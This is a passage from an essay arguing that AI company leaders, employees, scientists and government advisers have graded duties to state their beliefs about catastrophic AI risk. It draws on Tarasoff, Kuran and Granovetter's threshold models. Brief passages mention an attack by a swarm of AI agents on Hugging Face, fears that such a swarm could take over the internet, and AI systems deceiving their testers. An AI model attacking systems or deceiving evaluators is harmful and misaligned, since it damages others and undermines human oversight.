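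A statement that meets the duty should therefore contain the belief, the grounds for it and the speaker's uncertainty. The adviser who privately puts the chance of a takeover at 25% might say:

> "I think there's about a one in four chance that AI takes control away from humans in the next 20 years, if companies carry on as they are. They're trying to build systems that are better than us at almost everything, and nobody knows how to make sure those systems do what we want. The number is only my judgement. It could easily be 10% or 50%, and some good researchers think it's under 1%."

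The first sentence specifies what would happen, by when and under what conditions, so listeners don't have to guess what "risk" means. The second gives grounds they can examine. Grounds also help listeners combine several warnings. Ten experts who were all convinced by the same published argument provide much weaker evidence than ten who reached the conclusion separately, and listeners can't tell these cases apart if the experts give only their numbers.

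The last part, about uncertainty, can't replace the belief, because an adviser who says only that the future is uncertain and experts disagree has left out what they think. An adviser who has no number in mind needn't invent one. They can be candid by saying, if it is true, "I think this could well happen, and I'm frightened by it."

The statement is a complete warning even though it doesn't recommend a policy. The therapists in *Tarasoff* could likewise have told Tarasoff about the threat without advising her to leave town.

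The duty also doesn't require the adviser to repeat all this at every meeting. If they have published the belief where interested people can find it, they can give a talk on chip exports without mentioning an AI takeover. But an old interview doesn't excuse a misleading answer to a new question, and it didn't excuse Altman's first reply to Senator Blumenthal.

### What can outweigh the duty

These arguments support only a pro tanto duty to state the belief, meaning one that other considerations can outweigh. The duty to warn applies only when warning requires little sacrifice. A right to know can conflict with other people's rights, as when an adviser's grounds for the belief include something a colleague said in confidence. Schwartzman allows exceptions even for judges, though only in extraordinary cases.

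In *Tarasoff*, the majority considered privacy important both to the patient and to the treatment of mental illness, but decided that the danger to Tarasoff was more important. It still said that a therapist could break a confidence only when this was necessary to avert danger, and had to do so discreetly, preserving as much of the patient's privacy as possible. Likewise, an AI researcher whose fears come partly from secret test results can say that they consider a catastrophe likely and that some of their reasons are confidential, without revealing the results. Somebody who worries about engineered viruses also shouldn't explain how to make one.

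A serious threat to the advocate's safety or livelihood could justify withholding the belief, and so could good evidence that stating it would make a catastrophe more likely. Embarrassment is a much weaker reason. So is the fear that people will demand the wrong policy in response, because the advocate can argue against that policy in public.

The duty not to deceive is the hardest to outweigh, because an advocate can usually avoid deception without stating their belief. They can say, "I'd rather not give my own view on that." A senator may guess what the refusal means, but the guess will probably be right, so the refusal is unlikely to mislead. The duty to answer is somewhat weaker, since people sometimes have good reasons to refuse, and the duty to volunteer is the weakest. Someone who is justified in staying silent can still owe something afterward, as someone who justifiably breaks a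 promise does in Ross's example. An adviser who kept quiet to protect an important negotiation would owe the public an account of what they had believed, once the negotiation was over.

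## How one advocate's silence affects other speakers

An advocate's duty to volunteer a belief about AI risk weakens the more they stand to lose by speaking. But they stand to lose so much partly because other people who share the belief keep quiet. If 40 advisers privately expect a disaster and only two say so, officials will think the belief is rare and the two will look like cranks. A third adviser who sees how officials treat them has a good reason to stay quiet too. Advocates might therefore have a duty to one another, as well as to the public, to say what they believe.

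### How people hide a common belief from one another

The economist Timur Kuran (1989) describes a similar process in politics in *Sparks and prairie fires*. He wanted to explain why some revolutions surprise everybody. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fell, the CIA judged his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted that it would succeed. As late as December 1978, his lieutenants were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

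Kuran's explanation is that people who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak. He calls this *preference falsification*, which means conveying a preference in public that differs from the one a person would express in a secret ballot. In his model, people choose the public position *y* that gives them the largest total of

*R*(*y*) + *N*(*y* | *x*),

where *x* is their private preference. *R* is the value of their reputation, which improves as more people take the same side. *N* is the value of their integrity, which falls as their public position moves away from their private one. As the opposition grows, joining it becomes better for a person's reputation, so people who dislike the government less strongly begin to join too. The Shah's most sincere supporters held out longest.

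Kuran applied the theory to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991). He argued that people who hid their dislike of their governments "misled everyone, including themselves" about whether an uprising could succeed. Social scientists call it *pluralistic ignorance* when members of a group privately agree but each thinks their own view is unusual.

AI advisers risk losing access to officials rather than going to prison, but the same process could work on a smaller scale. An adviser who praises a scaling policy while privately wanting all development to stop is falsifying a preference, but an adviser who stays silent falsifies one only if listeners take the silence for a view.

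### Ten advisers who agree

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) offers a simple way to calculate how many people will act. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. Suppose ten advisers all believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. One will say so unprompted, one will speak after one other has, one needs two others, and so on up to an adviser who needs nine. The first adviser speaks, which prompts the second, then the third, until all ten have spoken.

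If the second adviser's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the boldest adviser still speaks, but nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to speak. One person speaks instead of ten, even though all ten advisers' beliefs are unchanged and their average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

Granovetter's example was a crowd of 100 people who might riot, each with a threshold for how many others had to riot before they would join. He imagined newspapers blaming a crowd of radicals when everyone joined in, and a single "demented troublemaker" when a gap in the thresholds stopped the riot at one person, even though the two crowds were almost identical. A senator who hears one alarmed adviser and nine silent ones could similarly mistake the silence for a lack of concern.

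Some advisers' silence matters much more than others'. In the original group, the adviser who speaks only after nine others have can refuse without silencing anyone else, but eight more people stay silent if the adviser who needs only one other refuses. An adviser who doesn't know their place in the order should expect their refusal to prevent 5.5 statements on average, including their own.

That is a strong reason to speak, but it depends on how easily one refusal would silence the rest of the group. Suppose instead that three advisers would speak unprompted, two would speak once one other person had, two once two others had, two once three had and one once four had. Any one of them could refuse and the other nine would still speak. Nobody knows which group real AI advisers resemble, because people don't publish their thresholds.

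Real people also don't wait for an exact number of others to act first. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, added a little randomness, so that people sometimes acted slightly early or late. They simulated groups of 100 whose thresholds varied around an average of 25. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, only about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation. With randomness, all of them did within 25 rounds, because somebody eventually acted early and brought participation up to the next person's threshold. In groups of ten, however, the results remained almost as unpredictable as before. One person's silence is therefore more likely to matter in a small circle of senior advisers than among thousands of researchers.

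### The complaint about being a minority voice

In their attack on their allies, Leahy and Alfour said that other people's silence had damaged their campaign. People had told them many times that they were "a minority voice" and that most of the AI safety community didn't want to stop all AGI progress immediately. They didn't say who, though they had been talking to politicians and investors as well as researchers. They also said that companies building AGI used this impression against them.

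Their explanation is plausible, but their allies may have kept quiet about a stop because they didn't want one. A commenter thought many of them believed that policies other than a pause would bring the risk below 10%. Granovetter warned that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes", which applies whether people interpret silence as hidden agreement or as indifference.

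The AI Impacts survey is more useful here because respondents didn't have to put their names to their answers publicly. Many were seriously concerned about the risk, but only a third wanted slower development. The AI safety community is a smaller and more worried group than the researchers surveyed, so a larger share of it may want a stop. But among AI researchers generally, Leahy and Alfour were probably in a minority on stopping.

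Eli Tyre applied the argument to the risk itself. He thought discussing extinction would be much less strange if 50 people from research institutes, funders and AI companies openly put the chance above 10%, instead of leaving that to Eliezer Yudkowsky. He suspected that policy staff were together preventing the Overton window from moving by all trying to stay inside it.

### Why policy staff discourage newcomers

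Tyre also reported that policy staff put pressure on others. Almost everyone he talked to in AI policy worried that newcomers would "poison the well". In his example, enthusiastic young people arrive in Washington and propose licences for AI developers to congressional staff, without knowing which coalitions matter or what could pass. The staff are polite to them but laugh about the meeting later over drinks. When an established organisation proposes something very similar six months afterwards, the staff associate the idea with fools.

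Tyre thought this effect was real, and there are good reasons to believe him. Congressional staff have little time to read reports, so they judge ideas partly by who supports them. A staff member who sees that a proposal is good may still drop it if they know colleagues are mocking it. This then harms people who had no part in the meeting. The same can happen in the threshold example. If the boldest adviser speaks so badly that each of the others now wants one more companion than before, nobody else will speak.

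But the newcomers in Tyre's example failed because they didn't understand Congress, not because they admitted they feared extinction. More preparation would have solved their problem. An experienced adviser can reasonably tell them to learn how a bill becomes law or let somebody else lead the meeting.

Tyre suspected, but wasn't sure, that good manners in Washington also meant avoiding scenarios that sound like science fiction. Better preparation can't solve this for newcomers, because the objection is to what they believe. As an outsider, he guessed that this pressure made everybody say similar things. One person he talked to disagreed with the general caution and wanted a new campaign group to choose its own message.

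Other people have described similar pressure. A commenter on Leahy and Alfour's post said that just before the 2023 pause letter appeared, a very senior figure in AI policy was calling it stupid and warning that it would make later policy work much harder. This may have been a sincere judgement about tactics, but younger colleagues who heard it would also have learned what a senior person thought of those who signed. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, one speaker complained about people who ask others to help them hide their beliefs about AI risk or their connections with groups that worry about it.

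The dialogue also discusses a "portfolio approach", in which some advocates are more open than others. This could work if the less open advocates don't disown the more open ones. Calling them extremists to look reasonable by comparison makes it harder for anyone else to be open.

### When agreement spreads by imitation

The public doesn't always learn more when more people speak. Suppose ten advisers study the evidence privately and then announce in turn whether AI is dangerous. Before studying the evidence, they all consider either answer equally likely, and each adviser's own reading has a 70% chance of being right. An adviser who is exactly undecided follows their own reading.

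The first two advisers say that AI is dangerous. The third adviser's reading suggests that it isn't, but that cancels only one of the two earlier readings. The third should still think there is a 70% chance that AI is dangerous, and so says that it is. The same reasoning applies to every later adviser. A senator who counted ten independent warnings would put the odds of danger at almost 4,800 to 1. But only the first two statements depended on the advisers' own readings, and those two justify odds of a little over 5 to 1.

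Everyone in this example is sincere, because the later advisers come to believe what they say. Agreement can also spread on matters that have no right answer. *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, a summary of an influential experiment, reports that a committed minority consistently overturned a group's convention once it made up about 25% of the group. It adds that activists' sweeping use of this result is controversial. If the result did apply to AI, a committed minority of speakers could make alarm the normal thing to express, whether or not it was justified.

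The ten advisers in the threshold example already held the belief, so even the tenth to speak would be telling a senator what they really thought. Listeners can't easily distinguish this from imitation. Organisers can help by collecting statements privately, asking each person for their own reasons, and publishing everything at once. This also means that no one has to go first. Even in the group where only one adviser would have spoken, each of the ten would now speak alongside nine others, which is enough for all of them. A joint letter offers the same protection, but its shared wording hides more of what each person thinks.

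### When people declare beliefs they don't hold

Leahy and Alfour advised readers to tell anyone they knew who privately wanted to stop AGI progress to say so publicly and unequivocally. This advice is aimed at people who already hold the view, but a community that expects declarations will also pressure people who don't. In Kuran's model, such pressure can lead people to misstate their views in either direction. As the Shah weakened, many of his supporters moved to Khomeini's side, although some of them still privately preferred the Shah.

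There may already be pressure of this kind among people who worry about AI. Effective altruists do much of the work on AI safety, and a sceptic of the risk wrote on one of their forums that there was "massive social pressure" there to take extinction seriously. The sceptic thought it was not uncommon for people to call the danger worryingly high out of diplomacy while privately considering it nonsense. Another commenter who leaned towards scepticism hadn't felt much pressure, and said the community had mostly ignored their arguments. Someone else pointed out that believers could be toning down their views for outsiders while sceptics toned theirs down for believers.

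Pressuring advisers to state their beliefs can replace an undercount of believers with an overcount. Suppose 40 of 100 advisers believe in a serious risk but only 20 say so. The public then undercounts the believers by 20. If pressure leads all 40 to speak, but also leads 20 doubters to say they believe in the risk, the public will overcount by 20. It will also have more trouble finding out who is sincere, because doubters who have publicly claimed to believe in the risk will be reluctant to admit their doubts.

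### What advocates owe one another

This argument alone gives an individual a reason to speak but not a firm duty. An adviser's silence might keep eight others quiet or might make no difference, and the adviser usually can't tell which. Kuran leaves the benefits of a revolution out of each person's calculation because one person among millions can barely influence the result. A senior adviser in a small group has more influence, and so a stronger reason to speak first.

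An adviser who wants concern about AI to become respectable, but waits to speak until nine colleagues have made it safe, unfairly leaves them to bear the whole risk. This doesn't show that everybody must speak alone whatever the risk, but it makes it hard to excuse an adviser who still refuses when colleagues offer to speak together and the danger to the adviser's career has become small.

The duty not to penalise other people's candour is much firmer. It doesn't require anyone to reveal a belief or guess other people's thresholds, and it is usually easy to meet. An adviser who shares a campaigner's fears shouldn't call the campaigner a crank in front of a senator, or warn colleagues against working with the campaigner because of those stated fears. The adviser may still say that the campaigner's bill is badly drafted. Tyre tried to follow a similar rule with quieter colleagues. He wished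 they would be more open, but didn't want to punish them for following a different standard.

Campaigners can penalise candour as well. One participant in the debate complained that Control AI had quoted Dario Amodei as giving a one in four chance of human extinction. Amodei had actually given a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. Another argued that using his statements to attack scaling policies gave company leaders a reason to be less clear. The reply was that leaders should state such beliefs whatever the consequences, and that people alarmed by what they hear may still object. It is fair to criticise Amodei for building something he considers so dangerous, but exaggerating his words will give other executives a reason to say less.

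Leahy and Alfour proposed a norm of general openness about grave risks. Such a norm is desirable provided that "I don't think the risk is serious" and "I don't know" are acceptable answers, because otherwise it would reward a particular belief.

### Whether this applies to policy views

The duty not to penalise people for being candid applies to their policy views as much as to their beliefs about risk. An adviser who thinks a pause is a mistake should argue against it, but shouldn't try to make its supporters unemployable.

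The reason to volunteer a view applies less easily to policies, because people who favour "a pause" may not favour the same one. One commenter on Leahy and Alfour's post thought a sufficient pause would mean asking the main chip companies to mostly shut down, not just asking AI companies to pause. Ten advisers who privately support several different pauses don't form a hidden majority for any of them. The number of experts who support a policy is also weaker evidence that it is right, since their support depends partly on political forecasts and values.

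In one respect, though, silence matters more for policy, because keeping quiet about a pause can make it less achievable, while keeping quiet about a danger doesn't directly change how dangerous AI is. If ten advisers each withhold their support because the other nine seem opposed, they help create the political obstacle they cite as their reason. An adviser in this position could say, "I'd support an international pause if enough other people did." This lets colleagues know that some support exists without implying that a pause is already within reach.

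## How the duty varies with the speaker's role

If the head of an AI company and a student with a blog both believe that AI could kill everyone, they still have different duties to the public. Neither may mislead people about that belief, but whether they must also answer questions about it, or volunteer it, depends on their role.

### What strengthens or weakens the duty

Creating the risk strengthens the duty to volunteer one's beliefs more than any other part of a speaker's role. Most people never agreed to bear the risk from AI, so whoever imposes it owes them at least a description of it. Special knowledge also strengthens the duty, because outsiders can't replace it. If a researcher who has tested an unreleased model says nothing, the public may never learn what the tests suggested, whereas it loses very little when someone who has read the same articles as everyone else stays silent.

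An official question strengthens the duty to answer. Legislators question experts to decide what the law should be, so a bad answer can affect millions of people. Speaking for an organisation complicates the duty, because listeners can't always tell whose view they are hearing. A spokesperson has no authority to present a private fear as the organisation's position, but can usually give it as their own.

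Confidentiality protects evidence more than beliefs, so an engineer who has promised to keep test results secret can still say what she fears. The duty to volunteer a belief is weaker when speaking would harm the speaker, but it matters what the speaker would lose. A landlord who knows about a gas leak can't excuse his silence by saying that his tenants would leave, because he earns their rent by exposing them to the danger. An executive who fears for the company's share price has a similarly poor excuse, while a junior engineer who would lose the right to stay in the country has a much better one.

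The table applies these factors to seven kinds of speaker. Speakers who must answer may still refuse to reveal secrets, as long as they say they are refusing.

| Speaker | If asked what they believe | If nobody asks |
|---|---|---|
| Company leader | Must answer | Must volunteer it |
| Company employee | Must answer officials; may openly decline elsewhere | Should volunteer it if senior or if they have evidence others lack; otherwise may stay silent |
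| Independent scientist | Must answer on their own subject | Has a weak duty to volunteer it, which grows if they join the public debate |
| Government adviser | Must answer the officials they advise | Must tell those officials; may usually stay silent in public while in the job |
| Witness at a hearing | Must answer | Must volunteer it if the hearing is about AI's dangers |
| Advocacy group employee | Must answer in their own name | Must volunteer it if their proposal would be unjustified without it |
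| Private citizen | May openly decline | May stay silent |

### Company leaders

Leaders of AI companies help create the risk, know more about it than outsiders and can usually withstand the consequences of speaking. Dario Amodei accepted a duty of this kind in May 2025, when he said that the producers of AI have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) makes clear that he was talking about jobs, though a campaigner could easily quote this as a promise about extinction. He thought AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Other leading AI executives had privately told the reporters that they shared this worry.

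If making a product obliges people to warn that it may put others out of work, as he argues, it surely also obliges them to warn that it may cause human extinction. Amodei has done this to some extent. In September 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He was candid about how worried he is but vague about the outcome, since a long depression and the death of everyone would both count.

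A year later, Amodei (2026) was more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He wrote that this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and he expected the scale to grow if AI became more powerful without safeguards. He gave a mechanism and a timeframe, but he quantified only the financial loss.

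In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a second essay that November, Amodei (2026) argued that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on people's choices and that the right choices could make it very small. He rejected the comparison to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed. He has a point, but a leader who says this should also say how likely people are to make the right choices. "Very small if everyone is careful" and "25% as things stand" can both be true, and someone who hears only the first will be wrongly reassured.

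### Leaders who warn and keep building

Many critics think that leaders of AI companies who are honest about the danger of their technology still shouldn't keep building it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he says, but thinks his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions" because he wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public. When Control AI publicised company leaders' statements about extinction in 2023, one commenter predicted that the public would be astonished both by the leaders' beliefs and by the mismatch between those beliefs and the leaders' actions.

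The critics are right that honesty about a danger doesn't give anyone permission to create it. A leader can meet the duty to warn while failing in a separate duty not to endanger people. Whether Amodei fails in that second duty depends on whether the world is safer with Anthropic in the race to build AI. His defence is that authoritarian states mustn't build it first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He wrote that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever stopped believing this.

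A leader who warns of catastrophe and continues to build AI also owes an explanation of how the two are consistent. People judge beliefs partly by conduct, so someone who hears him put the risk at 25% and then sees him raising money may conclude that he doesn't mean it. An academic can state the risk without having an opinion about remedies, but a chief executive has already chosen to continue at his own company and owes the public his reasons, even if he endorses no particular law.

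Amodei's reasons for opposing a pause are hard to separate. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but the danger from authoritarian states is an argument only against a pause that those states don't join. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party took part and, if not, to say that his other reasons are enough by themselves. The answer isn't obvious from the September essay, in which Amodei proposed four levels of coordination with China. The highest was a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* Amodei could answer Mowshowitz without committing to any campaign, and the public would learn whether he keeps developing AI because he has to or because he thinks it best.

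Leaders also hold evidence that outsiders need to judge these explanations. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, but Amodei conceded in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, considers this the most important line in the essay for her work on corporate disclosure. Amodei also promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Karpf doubts that evaluators could stay independent if they worked beside much better-paid staff whose jobs they might later want. Mowshowitz praises the commitment but says that the companies haven't given full employee-like access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Amodei has acknowledged a duty here that Anthropic has only partly met.

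### Company employees

Employees often know what their leaders know, but they have less control over the company and more to lose by speaking. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for more freedom to speak. They complained in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them.

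In the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", current and former employees of AI companies asked the companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and not to punish critics by withholding shares they had already earned. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They accepted that employees should use such a process before going public, once an adequate one existed. Until then, they said, employees should stay free to tell the public, without releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

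The signatories claimed a right to warn, without saying that employees have a duty to do so. But the right affects the duty, because employees can hardly owe the public a warning if giving it would ruin them. Four of the five signatories who still worked at the companies were anonymous, compared with two of the eight who had left. These numbers are tiny, but they fit what one would expect if employees feared retaliation.

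Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the named signatories, had left OpenAI that year. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report that he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but he couldn't have counted on that.

Such people have little legal protection. Most American protections for private employees cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and building a dangerous AI system may not be illegal. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and told a government body. They say California's SB 53 protects safety disclosures only when the danger involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

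A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect current and former AI company employees and independent contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending on 5 November.

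Even this bill would help someone reporting facts more than someone stating a belief. Jacob Coxon, for example, who resigned from Anthropic, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would make it cut corners later. His public warning that AI might kill everyone was about a substantial danger, but a court might not consider it specific. The Right to Warn signatories' request that companies tolerate "risk-related criticism" covers such a statement more directly, but companies would have to agree to it.

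Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of its shares. He pointed out that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. This makes it harder to dismiss his warning as advertising for Anthropic, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

The duty to state a belief doesn't require anyone to resign, however. Two senior colleagues supported Coxon publicly while keeping their jobs: Evan Hubinger, whose estimate is more than 10%, and Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising advanced AI. Marks wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If he is right, employees with more knowledge and influence also have greater concerns to disclose.

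Their example weakens the excuse, for other senior people at Anthropic, that speaking out would harm them personally. It is weaker evidence about other companies, because Anthropic has long presented itself as the one most concerned with safety, as Fortune (2026) notes. A senior safety researcher should normally volunteer their belief about catastrophic risk. A new engineer who knows nothing that colleagues haven't already made public may stay silent, but shouldn't tell a journalist that nobody at the company is worried.

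Forlini (2026), who reports on AI for Fortune, complained instead that Coxon hadn't told the public what to do about the danger. A frightening statement is more useful with a remedy attached. But Coxon's special knowledge came from working inside AI companies and gave him no particular insight into treaties or legislation. He owed the public his account of the danger much more than a plan. If he had waited until he had a plan, people would have learned less from him and learned it later.

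### Independent scientists

Scientists outside the companies haven't created the risk, and many aren't bound by the contracts that restrict employees. Their duty comes mainly from the trust people place in them as experts, so it grows when they use that trust to influence a debate.

The political scientist Roger Pielke described four roles for experts in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. He illustrated them with the example of a visitor looking for somewhere to eat. A *pure scientist* supplies general facts about nutrition and takes no interest in how the visitor uses them. A *science arbiter* answers the visitor's factual questions about the restaurants. An *issue advocate* recommends a particular restaurant, while an *honest broker* sets out all the options so that the visitor can choose. Pielke considers all four roles legitimate but objects to the *stealth issue advocate*, who claims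 only to report the facts while steering the visitor towards one restaurant.

A scientist who says "the science shows that we need a pause" in AI development is a stealth issue advocate. Experiments might show that AI systems deceive their testers, but the case for a pause also rests on values and political forecasts. A scientist who says that regulation would be premature because there is no scientific proof of extinction risk is also a stealth issue advocate, having decided without saying so how much proof people should need before they act.

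Pielke also explains that facts can settle a decision when people share the relevant values. If a tornado is heading for a building, everyone inside wants to live, so a reliable report of its path is nearly enough to decide what they should do. Facts can't settle a dispute about abortion, because people's values differ. AI extinction looks like the tornado, since hardly anyone wants to die. This may be why people so often treat a high estimate of the risk as if it were itself an argument for a pause. But experts disagree about whether AI will cause extinction, and some, like the invented Helen who feared an American pause, think a pause would be more dangerous than going without one.

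Pielke's scheme has no obvious place for a personal estimate of AI risk, which is neither an established fact nor a recommendation. Scientists needn't withhold such estimates for fear of becoming advocates, as some may do, if they present them as judgements.

A scientist can also state a belief and advocate a policy in the same speech. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a witness who had worked in AI since long before OpenAI existed told Canadian parliamentarians that worries about extinction went back decades and weren't a corporate publicity stunt. The witness praised chief executives for acknowledging the danger but disagreed that nobody could stop the race. The witness argued that governments could slow it by restricting access to computer chips and to energy for data centres. A listener could accept the account of the danger and reject the proposed restrictions, because the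 witness didn't present them as a scientific finding.

### Government advisers and witnesses

A witness who is invited to discuss AI's dangers and believes they include catastrophe should say so, even if the committee asks only about fraud, because members can't ask about a danger they have never heard of. A witness at a hearing on chip exports needn't raise the subject, but must answer if a member does. Matheny and Altman had both been asked, at least in part, about the gravest dangers, so neither could excuse a vague answer by saying that the subject hadn't come up.

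Many witnesses represent employers that have no agreed view on extinction. They can say so and then add, "Personally, I think it's a real possibility." If the full answer depends on secret information, they can state their belief in public and offer to explain the rest in a closed session.

Advisers who work inside government owe this duty first to the officials they advise. They must tell those officials what they believe, even if nobody asks, because doing so is part of the job. An adviser who expects an AI catastrophe but briefs the minister only about deepfakes has done the job badly.

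Government advisers' duty to the public is less clear. Ministers need to be able to discuss half-formed ideas in confidence, and they will soon stop listening to an adviser who publicly disagrees with them. This justifies public silence as long as private advice has a reasonable chance of working. If the minister ignores the warning, the adviser should eventually tell the public, after leaving the job if necessary. The adviser can do this without repeating what the minister said, since the belief is the adviser's own. An adviser should not publicly reassure people about a danger the adviser privately expects.

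### When an employer says something milder

Suppose a policy institute has 20 employees, 15 of whom put the chance of an AI takeover above 10%. Its website says only that AI "raises important questions of governance". One of the 15, an analyst named Ana, published her estimate on her own blog last year, with a note that it wasn't the institute's view.

Ana has stated her belief in the blog post, so she needn't repeat it in every report on data protection. But the post isn't enough when she presents the institute's milder position to a senator's staff. They probably haven't read it, and if the meeting is about the dangers of AI, they will assume she agrees with what she tells them. She can correct this in one sentence: "That's the institute's position, and I'm a good deal more worried myself."

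Ana's statement also cannot correct the impression the institute gives. Someone who reads both the website and her blog will think that one worried analyst works among 19 calmer colleagues. Only the institute can easily show otherwise, for example by surveying its staff anonymously and publishing the result. It could keep its cautious official position and add that three-quarters of its staff put the risk above 10%. The director who approves the website has a much stronger duty to arrange this than Ana does, although Ana should suggest it.

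The mild position can be honest. Organisations often agree on a statement that all their members can accept, and a group that works on data protection may have no reason to take a position on extinction. The mild position becomes misleading when the organisation presents it as what its experts think. If the institute forbids Ana to give her own view, she may reasonably keep her job and stay quiet for a time. But she should ask one of the five less worried colleagues, who can present the institute's position sincerely, to do so at meetings about AI's dangers.

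Labelling a view as personal doesn't always keep it separate from the employer. Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* explained that Hubinger's figure was his own estimate, but the computer scientist Cal Newport attributed the message to the whole company in his title, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Employers can therefore reasonably ask staff to label personal views clearly, but they shouldn't stop staff from expressing those views, particularly when the company is creating the risk.

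### Private citizens

Private citizens who are afraid of AI may keep their fear to themselves. They usually know nothing about AI that others don't, and nobody relies on them for an assessment. If a pollster asks, they can decline to answer, though they shouldn't claim to be unworried.

Citizens owe somewhat more when they ask for a law, because the duty of sincerity then applies to them too. A citizen who demands a pause because of job losses should believe that job losses justify one. Someone who gains a large audience by writing about AI also moves closer to the independent scientist's position, whatever their qualifications, because readers start to rely on what they say and draw conclusions from what they leave out.

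## What candour and policy endorsement cost an advocate

Advocates have a weaker duty to volunteer a belief when speaking would have serious consequences for them, so it matters how serious those consequences are. People who distinguish stating the risk from endorsing a policy often assume that officials will still listen to an expert who says AI might kill everyone, but will treat one who demands a pause as an activist. If so, it is reasonable to ask experts to state their beliefs about the risk without requiring their views on policy. Many of the advisers Eli Tyre described are more pessimistic and assume that just talking about extinction would lose them their audience.

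Most of the evidence on stating the risk comes from campaigners describing their own successes. Researchers have studied policy endorsement in experiments, but mainly on climate change and other non-AI subjects.

### What Soares learned from book endorsements

Before publishing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky sent advance copies to well-known people and asked for endorsements. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares calls the replies "pretty solid evidence" that people will listen to blunt warnings. His best figures are for national security professionals. He thinks he and Yudkowsky approached only seven. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.

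Five out of seven is impressive for a book with that title, but the sample is tiny. Even if the seven had been chosen at random from the profession, the true rate of strong praise could plausibly be from about 29% to 96%. They weren't chosen at random, and other groups were less forthcoming. Few of the celebrities who received unsolicited emails replied. Most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, though some of the officials praised the book privately. Soares tried to keep a table of every attempt, but it "devolved into chaos", so there is no overall response rate.

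When Soares wrote, none of the members of Congress who had privately praised the book to him would endorse it publicly. They evidently didn't think less of him for saying that AI could kill everyone, but they expected agreeing with him in public to hurt them. An adviser who fears the same thing has reason to.

An endorsement also doesn't show that the endorser shares the belief. Soares reprints seven endorsements of the book in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote that he was sceptical that AI was on course to cause extinction, but that the book's proposals for global guardrails deserved serious consideration. He was more comfortable with the policies than with the claim about the risk, the reverse of the usual assumption. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the U.S. Federal Reserve,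 called the book a compelling account of the risks without saying whether he agreed with it. Because the book both describes the danger and demands that governments stop it, praise for the whole book doesn't show which part was harder to accept.

Soares also says that his frank conversations with elected officials since mid-2023 have mostly gone well. This evidence is harder to weigh, because he can't share the details, and officials who agree to meet him probably have some idea what he will say. He adds that listeners notice embarrassment, so advocates who mention extinction as if it were shameful haven't tested candour. That may be true, but it makes his claim hard to refute, since he can blame any bad meeting on the speaker's manner.

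### Briefing lawmakers about extinction

Control AI, the group behind the truck in Parliament Square, has tried candour on a much larger scale. By August 2026 it had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries, according to its *Superintelligent AI*. It asks those in Britain to sign a four-sentence statement that mentions extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

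In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez writes that when she and her colleagues first showed the statement to staffers and MPs, all of them said, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." She sometimes believed them. Between September 2024 and February 2026 she gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person, and by the end more than 100 had signed.

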